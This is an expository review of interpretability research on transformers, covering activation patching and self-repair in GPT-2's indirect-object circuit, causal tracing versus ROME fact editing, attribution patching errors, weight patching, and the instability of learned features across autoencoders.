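This has the same form as the test by Kadu and colleagues, except that the change of input, along with everything it affects outside the component, replaces one earlier head. The interaction is 1 for the AND gate, −1 for the OR gate and 0 for addition. It is also 0 in a larger model if the later layers respond linearly between the states involved.

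Benchmarks can fail to reveal this problem. Some researchers test circuit-finding methods on small transformers that a program called Tracr builds from known algorithms. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction in 129 of these transformers and found that it was essentially zero for every component in 99 of them.

In GPT-2 small, restoring an attention head can have a much larger effect than removing it. The test used 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, and the corrupted prompt in each pair contained three different names, so no name was repeated. Restoring Name Mover Head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head. Removing it lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, which ranked twelfth among the heads.

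The heads that detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. Restoring one of them has almost no effect, because the corrupted prompt has no repeated name to detect, but removing one from the clean run does have an effect. When the researchers ranked all 144 heads by the effect of removal, the top 26 included all nine heads that supply the S-Inhibition Heads with information about the repetition. The top 26 by restoration included only one of the nine. Taking the top 26 heads from each ranking would therefore give two quite different circuits, each the same size as the published one.

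Across all heads, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. In GPT-2 small, it rose to 0.92 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the names, because the interaction tends to be small when the two inputs produce similar states.

### Which heads are backups

Wang and colleagues chose the Backup Name Mover Heads by disabling the Name Mover Heads and selecting the eight heads that then had the greatest direct influence on the output. Only four of these closely resembled the Name Mover Heads. Two of the others copied both names equally, and another copied the repeated name more strongly.

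Three of the four heads that resembled Name Mover Heads had about the same effect whether or not the Name Mover Heads were working, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no sign that these three took over. Other heads did respond when the Name Mover Heads were disabled. The effect of removing head 10.2 grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 went from hurting the task by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

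The original selection may explain some of this. It required a head to have a strong influence after the others were disabled, whether or not that influence had grown. The two groups also disabled heads differently. Wang and colleagues used average states, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues used states from individual corrupted prompts.

Some of the compensation comes from the two Negative Name Mover Heads, which normally work against the right answer by pushing the output away from the names they attend to. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the recovery after disabling the Name Mover Heads to these two heads. One of them, head 10.7, normally lowers the logit difference by 1.25 but raises it by 0.27 once the Name Mover Heads are disabled. Part of the recovery therefore happens because these heads stop opposing the right answer, and doesn't involve a second copy of the name-moving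 mechanism.

Removing S-Inhibition Head 8.6 and letting the later Head 10.7 recompute halved 10.7's harmful effect, from 1.25 to 0.62. This suggests that an earlier head can greatly influence what a later one writes, even if their outputs then combine almost additively. The result doesn't contradict the figure of 2.62% from Kadu and colleagues, who studied different later heads and set their outputs by hand.

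Groups of heads also interact. Disabling the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but disabling all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference by 1.44 while the circuit is working but lower it by 1.08 once the circuit is disabled, so disabling them too restores some of the logit difference. Disabling these outside heads only while the circuit is intact would not reveal this reversal.

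Finding every interaction of this kind would require testing every combination of heads, and the 26 heads in the circuit alone have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues found the backups because they already had a hypothesis about which heads did the same job, so they could disable those heads together.

### Self-repair in other models

Later work found similar compensation beyond the IOI task. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled attention layers in a seven-billion-parameter language model while it completed factual statements such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each layer, they compared the *direct effect*, measured with the other layers held fixed, to the *total effect*, measured after the later layers recompute.

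For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers also lose the input they received from the disabled layer. Another attention layer often contributed more than before, and later MLPs that had been suppressing the answer suppressed it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

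Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads might result from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself may sometimes damage components, which would reward robustness much as dropout does, but they did not test this.

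Disabling a component can have a total effect of zero for two different reasons. Suppose a component outputs 3. If a later component normally outputs 0 but outputs 3 when the first is disabled, the total is 3 either way. If the later component always subtracts whatever the first one adds, the total is 0 either way. Disabling the first component alone has no effect in either arrangement, but only the first arrangement contains a backup.

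Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads in several families of models on ordinary training text. They define self-repair as the difference between the measured change in the correct word's logit and the change expected from the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and disabling it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

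Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from word to word. After losing a head, the model sometimes recovered almost nothing and sometimes predicted better than before. An average such as 70% therefore can't be used to correct the measured effect of a particular head on a particular prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda are somewhat reassured that repair is only partial, since the remaining 30% of a large effect is usually still visible. For head 9.9 in the IOI task, though, removing the head had only about a ninth of the effect of restoring it.

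Part of self-repair comes from the final normalization step rather than from attention heads or MLPs. Before a transformer produces its logits, it divides the final state by a measure of that state's size. Removing a head often makes the state smaller, so the divisor is smaller and the remaining contributions grow. Suppose the right word has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the rest grows by 2% when the head is removed. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a fall of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for 30% of self-repair.

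More recent evidence suggests that some compensation comes from a process that also operates when nothing is disabled. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, while layers further apart mostly added unrelated or reinforcing content.

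The pattern was absent early in training and gradually grew stronger. Patrawala and colleagues also changed the strength of one layer's contribution and found that the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. They interpret this as layers adding candidate features, some of which the next layer removes.

Such a correction could look like self-repair in an ablation experiment. If one layer adds 1.0 to a logit and the next removes 0.3 of it, disabling the first layer lowers the logit by only 0.7. With the second layer held fixed, the logit would fall by the full 1.0, so Rushing and Nanda's formula would give a self-repair of 0.3, although no component had taken over the first layer's function. This can't explain the backup heads in the IOI circuit, because GPT-2 was one of the two families without the pattern. In the other five, distinguishing a backup from a correction that has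 shrunk requires measuring the change in each later layer's contribution, as McGrath and colleagues did, as well as the change in the output.

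## Factual recall, where patching and editing point to different layers

Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2 XL outputs "Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the layers that supply the city by damaging the model's input and restoring its internal states one at a time. They then changed the weights at the site they had found, and the model gave a new answer. For about a year, the restoration and editing results seemed to confirm each other.

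### How causal tracing found the middle layers

Their method, *causal tracing*, is a form of denoising in which random noise corrupts the input. They added noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", which usually made the model stop giving the right answer, "Seattle". They then restored one state to its clean value and let the later layers recompute. The effect of a state is how much restoring it raises the probability of "Seattle". Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. States at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, as expected so close to the output. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered at most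 1.6.

A restored state may already contain the answer, or it may only identify the subject clearly enough for later MLPs to look the answer up. To distinguish these cases, Meng and colleagues restored states while holding the MLPs at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention in the same way produced no such difference between layers. They concluded that middle-layer MLPs recall facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well.

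### From tracing to rank-one edits

Meng and colleagues tested this with *Rank-One Model Editing* (ROME), which changes one weight matrix in one layer. They treated this matrix, W, which turns an MLP's hidden units k into its output, as a memory in which k is a key and Wk is the value stored under it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. Average the hidden units at the subject's last token over 50 short random contexts, which gives a key k\*.
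2. Use gradient descent to find an output v\* that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing what kind of thing the model takes the subject to be.
3. Change the matrix so that it returns v\* for k\*:

new W = W + (v\* − Wk\*) bᵀ, where b · k\* = 1

The row vector bᵀ determines which other keys the edit affects, and ROME sets it so that the edit affects typical text as little as possible. The added matrix is one column times one row, so it has rank one.

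After ROME edited each of 7,500 false statements into GPT-2 XL, the model always gave the new answer a higher probability than the original, and it did so for 96.4% of paraphrases. It still gave the right answer a higher probability for 75.4% of prompts about similar subjects, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning one layer scored 87.9% on paraphrases but only 40.4% on similar subjects. ROME's edits generalized best at the subject's last token and around layer 18, close to the peak found by tracing. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts.

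### Tracing one fact doesn't predict where to edit it

That agreement was between averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether it also held for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters and 28 layers, and then edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers. Their *rewrite score* is the rise in the false answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise.

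Many facts had their strongest tracing effects in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Editing layer 6, ROME's default, nevertheless gave an average score of 99%. At that layer, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of its edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explained:

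| Predictor | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer was edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures exaggerate the contrast somewhat. ROME scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation left to explain, and much of the 94.7% may come from that one layer. But the result also held where there was more variation. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods on five problems: inserting a false fact, restoring the answer the model gave under noise, erasing a fact, strengthening it, and forcing the right answer when the subject is noisy. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most with the last problem, which closely imitates the tracing experiment and has little practical use.

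Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. An edit in one layer might then override what five or ten other layers contribute. Meng and colleagues made a similar conjecture, citing evidence that exchanging a transformer's layers changes its behaviour very little. Hase and colleagues, however, cite evidence that arbitrary swaps badly damage the model. They leave their own hypothesis for others to test.

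### How an edit can work where no fact was stored

Makelov and colleagues offer a more specific explanation, based on the dormant directions they had found in MLPs. For example, suppose an MLP has two hidden units. The first is 1 for the Space Needle and 0 for every other subject, and the second is always 0. The output weights are (0, 1), so the MLP outputs 0 for every subject and doesn't affect any answer about cities.

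Suppose also that an output of 5 would make later layers answer "Paris". The key is (1, 0) and the value is 5. With b = (1, 0), ROME changes the weights to (5, 1), so the MLP now outputs 5 for the Space Needle and 0 for everything else. The edit works even though this layer contained no fact to replace. It needed only a hidden state that distinguishes the subject and an output that later layers can use.

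The general argument compares an edit with an intervention on one direction. If the edit adds a bᵀ to W, it adds (b · x)a to the MLP's output for any hidden state x. Removing the part of x along a direction v, which may have any length, instead adds −(v · x)Wv. To make the two agree, Makelov and colleagues chose

v = αW⁺a + u

where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, α is a scaling constant and u lies in the null space of W. The first part pushes the output along a. The second has no effect on the output by itself, but it makes v · x follow b · x, so the intervention responds to the right subject.

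In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, this intervention closely matched ROME. Without u, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. Conversely, a patch along one direction could be turned into a permanent rank-one edit with almost the same effect on the model's predictions. If most MLPs between the subject and the answer contain suitable directions, as Makelov and colleagues argue, edits should succeed in many layers regardless of what those layers normally do.

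The close match begins slightly above layers 15 to 18, where tracing and ROME's generalization peaked, so the account is less secure for the layers that mattered most to Meng and colleagues. Makelov and colleagues also didn't compare the interventions on paraphrases, only on their rewrite scores and how much they disturbed the MLP's output overall. They don't call the edits illusory, because an edit is supposed to change the model. But a successful edit doesn't show that the layer stored the original fact.

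### Changing the noise or the measure moves the peak

Tracing results also depend on how the experimenter damages the prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of facts, either adding noise to a subject such as "The Eiffel Tower" or replacing it with another, such as "The Colosseum". When they restored five neighbouring MLPs at a time at the subject's last token, the effects peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but that peak hardly stood out with a swapped subject. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

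Measuring the result differently changed which token seemed important. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects at the subject's last token and divided them by the effects at its middle tokens:

| Damage to the subject | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise and the logit difference, the middle tokens mattered more than the last one, the opposite of what the original measure showed. This is probably partly because equal increases in the logit difference don't raise probability by equal amounts. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 1% and "Rome" 99%, raising the logit difference by 2 increases the probability of "Paris" by about 6 points, while raising it by 4 increases it by about 35. The second effect is twice as large in logits but almost six times as large in probability, so measuring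 probability exaggerates the effect of the strongest site.

Restoring several layers together also influenced the results. At the peak, the joint effect of restoring three, five and ten MLPs was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of their separate effects, while restoring single MLPs gave only a weak peak at layer 15. The middle layers may therefore work together, or restoring them together may block corrupted information that would otherwise re-enter between them.

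Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping subjects because noise produces inputs unlike anything in training. Their evidence comes from the IOI task in GPT-2 small. On clean prompts, the Name Mover Heads gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the right name. After noise, they split it between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads fully recovered the logit difference after a name swap, but only about half of it after noise. So the noise seems to have damaged the mechanism as well as removing information.

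This doesn't make the layer-16 peak an artefact, and Zhang and Nanda don't say that it is. In some arithmetic tasks, swapping gave sharper peaks than noise. Noise and swapping also remove different information. Noise can hide that the subject is a landmark at all, whereas swapping in the Colosseum still leaves a landmark in a European capital, so the swap mainly tests for what separates Paris from Rome. Hase and colleagues traced with noise and probability, and also set states to zero as a check, so it remains open whether tracing with swapped subjects would predict edits any better.

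### When a gradient replaces the patch

Patching every component separately is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects with *attribution patching*, which multiplies the change in a component's state by the gradient of the output with respect to that state. One backward pass gives estimates for every component. The method assumes that the output changes linearly with the state. If the output is instead the square of the state, and a patch moves the state from 1 to 3, the true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The gradient at 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4.

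Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that this error was much larger for facts than for IOI. They averaged the error over the five components with the largest true effects and divided it by the full range of effects. One correction adds the second-order term, which accounts for the curvature and supplies the missing 4 in the example. Another divides the patch into five steps and corrects each one.

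| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The corrections almost eliminate the error for IOI but barely reduce it for facts. Some of this difference may come from the type of damage, because the factual prompts had a random token in third position, which is a harsher change than swapping one name for another.

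The relevant curvature comes mostly from how the later network responds to the patch, and it had almost no correlation (0.04) with the curvature of the patched component itself. This kind of error can cause attribution patching to underrate a component. In GPT-2's IOI circuit, head 4.11 has the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. Zhang and Wang propose dividing the second-order term by the original estimate to flag untrustworthy results. Their threshold is 0.3, and head 4.11 scored 1.32.

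Averaging attribution patching estimates over more prompts doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that the method tends to misjudge the same components in the same direction from one prompt to the next. They measured the true effects on a few prompts and used each attention head's average error to correct its estimates on others. For factual completion in two Qwen models, this cut the error in the heads' average effects by 75% to 79%. A map of factual recall based on uncorrected gradient estimates could therefore be wrong about the same sites, however many facts it covers.

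### Patching weights instead of states

Even an exact patch of a state can't show whether a layer produced the information or received it from earlier layers. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, avoid this problem by changing the weights that compute the states instead of patching the states. They fine-tuned four language models on invented facts about films, such as which actors had starred together. They then ran each original model, using the fine-tuned weights only at chosen tokens.

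Using the new weights only at the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt almost matched the fully fine-tuned model. Using them everywhere except those two places gave an accuracy near zero. The models can therefore add a new fact to the state while reading the actor's name, as Meng and colleagues proposed for older facts, or recall it at the last token, just before answering. Some prompts needed both routes, while one was enough for others.

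At the last token, the attention weights could come from a model trained on similar sentences without the tested facts, but the feed-forward weights in the final layers had to come from a model that had learned those facts. These final layers are a different site from the middle-layer MLPs at the subject. The last token also mattered more in some models than in others. Without the new weights there, GPT-2 XL, where Meng and colleagues found their early site, kept much more of its accuracy than the other three models, whose accuracy fell almost to zero.

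In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of swap for single attention heads and neurons, but studied instruction following rather than facts. They copied weights from an instruction-tuned model into its base model and scored each swap by how far it restored an internal direction associated with following the instruction. For the instruction to write in capital letters, patching states pointed to attention heads in the middle layers, while patching weights pointed to neurons in early layers.

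The two sets seem to be stages of one mechanism, in which the early neurons help to produce a signal that the heads collect and route. Disabling a few of the heads badly damaged the behaviour, but adding them to the base model restored little of it. Adding the early neurons restored much more. Sun and colleagues also traced which neurons supplied the top 20 heads, and on average about 35% of those neurons were ones they had already found with weight patching.

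A swap of this kind is better evidence about storage than a ROME edit, because the new weights come from training and nobody optimized them to produce the answer at that site. But it can only locate differences between two models with the same architecture. It may also miss a component whose new weights work only alongside changes elsewhere, just as restoring one input of an AND gate has no effect while the other input is still off.

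### Four questions about one fact

Suppose that the MLP in layer 10 is the only one that supplies "Seattle", at the last token of "Space Needle", and that attention in layer 30 copies it to the end of the prompt. The right site then depends on the question:

| Question | Site |
|---|---|
| Which weights store the fact? | The MLP in layer 10 |
| Where does the answer pass in normal use? | The residual stream at the subject from layer 10 to layer 30, then at the end of the prompt |
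| Where is restoring a state enough? | All of those places, and earlier states that let layer 10 identify the subject |
| Where can an edit change the answer? | Possibly any MLP before layer 30 that can recognize the subject and outweigh "Seattle" |

In this model, a successful edit in layer 6 and a strong tracing effect in layer 17 would both be correct results. The mismatch that Hase and colleagues found is therefore a contradiction only if we treat both experiments as tests of storage. They conclude much the same, and add that editing may then provide no further evidence for a location found by tracing. The small overlap between state patching and weight patching is also not a conflict if state patching finds where a signal takes effect and weight patching finds where training encoded it.

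Probability and the logit difference are computed from the same runs, so when they give different results, the difference lies in what counts as a large effect. A gradient estimate that differs from the result of an exact patch is wrong, and running the patch gives the correct value.

Even once the question is specified, noise may disrupt the mechanism under study and so give a misleading picture of where restoration works. It is also unclear which weights hold the facts a model learned in its original training. The tracing results favour middle MLPs at the subject, but they concern states rather than weights, and the weight-swapping results cover only facts added later, some of which the models recalled in their final layers. Researchers could swap weights between checkpoints saved before and after a model first learned a fact, although training would have changed much else in between.

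## Concepts stored in blocks of coordinates, compared across separately trained models

In the weight-swapping experiments on factual recall, one model was a fine-tuned copy of the other, so every weight had a counterpart. Networks trained from different random weights have no such correspondence and may store the same concept in different coordinates, so an intervention designed for one network has to be translated before it can be tried in another.

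For some learning methods, researchers have proved how much the coordinates can differ between runs. *Independent subspace analysis*, for example, splits data into groups of coordinates, or *blocks*, that vary independently of one another. Under its assumptions, two runs will find the same blocks, but they may order them differently and use different coordinates inside each one. This property is called *block identifiability*.

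Suppose a block holds the position of an object. One model stores it as (x, y) and another as (x + y, x − y), so an object at (5, 1) is stored as (5, 1) in the first model and (6, 4) in the second. To move the object to (0, 1), an experimenter can set the whole block to (0, 1) in the first model or (1, −1) in the second. But setting only the block's first coordinate to 0 moves the object to (0, 1) in the first model and (2, −2) in the second.

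### Which changes of coordinates preserve an abstraction

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, work out when this kind of translation is safe. They start from a constructive causal abstraction in which each concept depends on exactly one block, and they consider only interventions that set complete blocks to fixed values. They then apply an invertible change of coordinates, T, to the whole state. They prove that every abstraction built on the blocks survives if, and only if, T does nothing more than the following:

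1. It changes the coordinates inside each block, in any invertible way.
2. It moves the coordinates to new positions.

An abstraction still holds after a change of coordinates if each concept still depends on one block of coordinates, and setting the concept still means setting that block to fixed values. The analyst has to update which block corresponds to which concept. To read a concept after the change, the analyst finds where its block went, undoes the change inside the block, and applies the original reading rule. The change inside a block can be arbitrarily non-linear, but it can't depend on coordinates in other blocks.

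This updating procedure is one half of the proof. For the other half, Zaghw and colleagues consider an abstraction that discards nothing, because each concept is the complete value of its block. If this abstraction still holds in the new coordinates, each old block must depend on a single new group. That dependence must also be invertible, since otherwise two different states in the new coordinates would correspond to the same old state. T can therefore only have changed coordinates within blocks and rearranged the blocks.

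Their two-variable example shows what goes wrong when a change of coordinates mixes the blocks. X₁ and X₂ are each 0 or 1, and each is a block with its own concept. The new coordinates are Y₁ = X₁ XOR X₂ and Y₂ = X₂. This change is invertible, because X₁ = Y₁ XOR Y₂, but Y₁ depends on both original blocks. Setting X₁ to 0 changes only the two states in which X₁ is 1:

- The old state (1, 0) becomes (0, 0). In the new coordinates, this is a move from (1, 0) to (0, 0).
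- The old state (1, 1) becomes (0, 1). In the new coordinates, this is a move from (0, 1) to (1, 1).

The other two states, which are (0, 0) and (1, 1) in the new coordinates, stay where they are. Afterwards Y₁ always equals Y₂, so setting X₁ to a constant now means copying Y₂ into Y₁. The value written to Y₁ therefore depends on the current state. An experimenter who mistook Y₁ for X₁ and set Y₁ to 0 would instead make X₁ equal to X₂. The two descriptions still make the same predictions if we allow copying as an intervention, but the first concept no longer has its own block.

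A change of coordinates that breaks some abstractions may leave others intact. Suppose four binary variables are split into two blocks, {X₁, X₂} and {X₃, X₄}, with the concepts X₁ XOR X₂ and X₃ XOR X₄. Replacing X₁ with X₁ XOR X₃ and X₂ with X₂ XOR X₃ mixes the blocks, but the first concept is unchanged because X₃ enters it twice and cancels. For example, (1, 0, 1, 0) becomes (0, 1, 1, 0), and the first concept is 1 in both. An abstraction whose first concept was the pair (X₁, X₂) would break, because recovering X₁ would now require X₃, which is in the second block.

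### Starting from the right blocks

The theorem assumes that the models are deterministic and the abstraction is exact. Its most important assumption is that the analyst already has the right blocks and knows which concept belongs to each, and it provides no method for finding them.

Geiger, Harding and Icard's circuit with an unused D₁ shows how much the result depends on the choice of blocks. They translated its variables, D₁ and D₂, into B₁ = D₁ and B₂, which is 1 when D₁ equals D₂. This is the XOR mixture above, except for the order of the variables and an exchange of 0 and 1. No permitted change leads to the stepwise algorithm if D₁ and D₂ are the blocks, but the circuit already implements that algorithm if the blocks are B₁ and B₂. The theorem applies to either choice.

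Block size also matters. If one block contains the whole state, every invertible change is safe, but the only possible intervention is to replace the whole state. With smaller blocks, interventions can be more specific, but fewer invertible changes are safe.

### Moving an intervention between autoencoders

Zaghw and colleagues also tried transferring interventions between *autoencoders*, networks that compress an input into a short code and then reconstruct the input from that code. They generated each ten-number observation from two pairs of hidden factors, (s₁, u₁) and (s₂, u₂), by adding a non-linear function of the first pair to a non-linear function of the second. The autoencoders all had the same structure, in which the code had two blocks of two numbers and each block passed through its own decoder.

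They trained a reference autoencoder and ten others, then transferred interventions in four steps:

1. Use labelled examples to find which reference block holds s₁ and which holds s₂.
2. Use unlabelled observations to match the reference blocks with those of another autoencoder, and fit a linear map plus a constant between each matched pair.
3. To set s₁ to a new value, change its reference block as little as possible. This rule is necessary because the block also holds u₁, so many block values have the same s₁.
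4. Send the edited block through the fitted map, put it into the other autoencoder's code, and decode.

They compared the decoded result with the observation the true generating process produces when only the chosen factor changes. The errors below are squared errors divided by the variance of the observations, so 0 is perfect and always guessing the average would score 1.

| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | Error after setting s₁ | Error after setting s₂ |
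|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.0073 | 0.0074 | 0.0074 |
| Seed 2 | 0.0079 | 0.0119 | 0.0105 |
| Seed 3 | 0.0078 | 0.0093 | 0.0103 |
| Seed 5 | 0.0078 | 0.0106 | 0.0110 |
| Seed 10 | 0.0078 | 0.0095 | 0.0109 |

The transferred interventions worked well, with errors 20% to 51% above those of plain reconstruction. But the table leaves out six of the ten additional autoencoders because their reconstruction errors, about 0.10, exceeded the cut-off of 0.01 that the researchers had set in advance. Excluding them is reasonable for a test of transfer between good models, but the results then don't show how well interventions transfer when training goes less well.

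The conditions were also favourable because the decoder's structure matched the process that generated the data. No later network used the edited code to compute anything, so the experiment could test whether an edit changes the right factor but not whether a model relies on that factor.

### Comparing two networks without naming an algorithm

Zaghw and colleagues can carry an abstraction over to another model only if they already know what it is. Sun and Toneva ask whether two networks share an interpretation even when that interpretation is unknown.

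By their criterion, equivalent interpretations have the same implementations, so they compare two interpretations by measuring the distance between their sets of implementations. For each implementation in either set, they find the nearest one in the other set, and the largest of these gaps is the distance between the sets (the *Hausdorff distance*). For example, suppose implementations are points on a line, and one interpretation has implementations at 0 and 1 while the other has them at 0 and 3. The distance is 2, because the point at 3 is 2 away from the nearest point in the other set, which is at 1. One network fits both interpretations, because both sets contain the point 0, but the interpretations aren't equivalent, because the sets' other points differ.

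Nobody can list every implementation, so their algorithm, *Congruity*, samples some. It makes variants of each network by altering components that don't affect the behaviour, on the assumption that such changes leave the interpretation alone. It then repeats two comparisons:

1. Are two variants of the first network more alike than a variant of the first and a variant of the second?
2. Are two variants of the second network more alike than a variant of the second and a variant of the first?

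Two networks count as alike if a linear map can turn the states of each into those of the other with little error. If the networks share an interpretation, variants should resemble their own network more than the other about half the time, which gives a score of 1. The score is 0 if variants always resemble their own network more.

Sun and Toneva first tested this on networks with known algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that look for repeated numbers without sorting, and made 100 transformers for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one non-sorting network averaged 0.01. So the score also reflects how closely related two algorithms are.

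Sun and Toneva next compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification, for which the two families have different circuits. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters scored as equivalent, which suggests that researchers could study the small one to learn about the large one. Two of the smaller Pythia models also resembled particular GPT-2 models more than expected, and Sun and Toneva could only guess why.

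A third test compared two tasks within GPT-2, predicting the next token and naming a word's part of speech. The score was 0.48 over all tokens. It was clearly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, but not for articles or prepositions. This was expected, because grammar largely determines where a sentence or bracket can end. But the baseline of 0.48 is hard to interpret, because both sets of states came from the same model.

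Their theory shows when similar states are good evidence of similar interpretations. Let d be the difference between the two networks' states, and let κ₁ and κ₂ be the largest distances between two implementations of the same interpretation. Leaving out error terms, they prove that

d / (L + 1) ≤ distance between interpretations ≤ d + κ₁ + κ₂

where L limits how much a small change in the circuit can change the states. Very different states therefore rule out close interpretations. Similar states guarantee close interpretations only if κ₁ and κ₂ are small, which they aren't when an interpretation is so general that very different networks implement it.

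The score depends on how the experimenter makes the variants, because that choice sets the level of detail at which the networks count as the same. For indirect objects, Sun and Toneva altered attention heads outside the published circuits, so a mistake in those circuits would affect the comparison. They also point out that establishing equivalence alone doesn't identify the shared interpretation.

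A high score doesn't show where to intervene either. Suppose one network stores (x₁, x₂) and another stores (x₁ + x₂, x₂). A linear map converts each exactly into the other, but it mixes the two blocks in a way that Zaghw and colleagues' theorem rules out. Setting the first coordinate to 0 makes x₁ equal 0 in the first network but −x₂ in the second.

### Sparse autoencoders of different sizes

Most researchers who intervene on learned features use neither method. They train a sparse autoencoder, whose features add up to an approximation of the state:

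state ≈ constant + (coefficient 1 × direction 1) + (coefficient 2 × direction 2) + …

Each direction is a feature, and the set of features is a *dictionary*. A researcher removes a feature by subtracting its term from the state. Two dictionaries for the same network layer may both reconstruct its states well but contain different features to remove.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger dictionary might have nine, one for each combination, and use only one for a blue square. Training rewards having few active features, so it favours the nine combinations. Removing the "blue" feature from the small dictionary's description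 of a blue square leaves a square without a colour. The large dictionary has no "blue" feature, and removing its "blue square" feature deletes the shape as well as the colour but has no effect on blue circles.

Some features in a large dictionary for GPT-2 small appear to be combinations of other features. A second sparse autoencoder, trained on the dictionary's 49,152 directions, described a feature for Albert Einstein as a sum of features for scientists, famous people, Germany and a few other things. These components resembled the features of smaller dictionaries trained directly on the network. But the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the large dictionary's features are not simply sums of the smaller dictionaries' features.

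Larger dictionaries also contain features that smaller ones lack. Of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size. Adding such features to the smaller dictionary usually improved its reconstructions, whereas adding features it already had in some form usually made them worse. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a complete list of basic features, and advise researchers to choose a size that suits the task.

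### The same training data with another random seed

The problem remains when the dictionaries are the same size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features of two dictionaries one to one so that the pairs were as similar as possible, first comparing the directions that write to the state and then those that read from it. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

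By this standard, two dictionaries for a layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Even across nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of features appeared in just one. Many of these were still easy to interpret, such as a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in nearly every other dictionary, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in almost none. Removing unstable features damaged the model's predictions less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed. Longer training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at around 8%.

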